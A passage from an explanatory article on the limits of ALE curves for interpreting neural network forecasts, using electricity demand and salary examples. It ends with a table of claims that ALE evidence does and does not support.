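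The risk grows with the number of inputs. Molnar and colleagues calculate that testing 50 irrelevant inputs at the 5 percent level gives a 92 percent chance of at least one false discovery. The figure would differ for neighbouring lags, whose curves are not independent. But an analyst who looks through several hundred ALE curves for an interesting bump will probably find one by chance.

Zhu and Apley regard such failures as faults of the model, since an explanation method can only interpret the model it receives. That defence is fair if the aim is to audit the model, but someone who wants to learn about demand is still misled. They should check the network's errors on new data, especially in the part of the range the curve is meant to explain, because a network with a low error over the whole year can still forecast the hottest week badly.

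Inputs that were correlated during training may also separate later, for example when a building's owner starts to control two temperatures that used to move together. In the earlier example, the models $f_c$ agree as long as $x_1 = x_2$. At $x_1 = 0.8$ and $x_2 = 0.3$, they predict 0.89 for $c = 0$, 0.39 for $c = -1$ and 2.39 for $c = 3$. Zhu and Apley consider direct effects especially useful when correlations might break. That is true if the inputs moved separately often enough in the training data to estimate those effects. If not, the ALE curve shows how the network would respond to the first small separations, but not whether that response is right.

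Averaging several networks may not solve the problem. *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021) reports that when models differ widely on stress tests, their average can perform worse than the best of them. The ALE curve of an average of the models $f_c$ is the curve for the average value of $c$, which may not be close to the correct one.

The way demand responds to the inputs may change even if the inputs stay correlated as before. If many households replace gas boilers with electric heat pumps, each degree of cold adds more to electricity demand than it used to. A network trained before the change will still have its old slopes, so recomputing its ALE curve with new weather data will not reveal the change. It would show up in growing forecast errors on cold days.

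### What a surprising curve can expose

Knowledge of the world can help test a network even when the network's ALE curves cannot establish facts about the world. If the ALE curve for temperature shows predicted electricity demand rising as freezing weather gets milder, engineers have good reason to investigate. Forecast accuracy alone might not have revealed the problem. ALE can therefore be defended as a debugging tool without the causal assumptions.

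A surprising curve does not always mean that the network is faulty, however, because the network may have split an effect oddly between two correlated readings, as $f_c$ does with $c = -2$. That network forecasts well until the readings stop moving together, so it may be acceptable for routine use but dangerous for scenarios. To check for this, the analyst can move both readings together and redraw the curve. If the joint curve also has the wrong direction, correlation between these two readings does not explain it.

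Experts may also compare a direct effect with what they know about the total effect. In the salary example, a falling ALE curve is correct because the model holds school funding fixed, but most people would find it suspicious because they would expect graduates from richer families to earn more. The random forest's rising curve looked plausible but had the wrong sign, so an analyst who chose between models by common sense alone could have rejected the better one.

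### Wordings the evidence supports

Take a network that forecasts electricity demand, with an ALE curve for the latest temperature reading that falls by 200 MW per degree around 0 °C:

| Wording | Does the ALE evidence support it? |
|---|---|
| "On mornings near 0 °C, a slightly higher latest reading lowers this network's forecast on average, with its other inputs unchanged." | Yes, if the bin is narrow and holds enough mornings |
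| "Networks trained on these data respond this way." | Only if several retrained networks have similar curves |
| "The network ignores humidity." | A flat curve is not enough, because opposite effects can cancel |
| "Humidity has no effect on demand." | No. Humidity may act through other inputs, or the network may have missed its effect |
| "The network has learned how heating works." | No. Many different computations could produce the same curve |
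| "Each extra degree lowers demand by 200 MW." | Only with accurate slopes, no omitted common causes, and no effects through other inputs, such as later temperature readings |
| "If this morning had been 15 degrees warmer, the forecast would have been 3,000 MW lower." | No. The analyst should run the network on a realistic version of that warmer morning |
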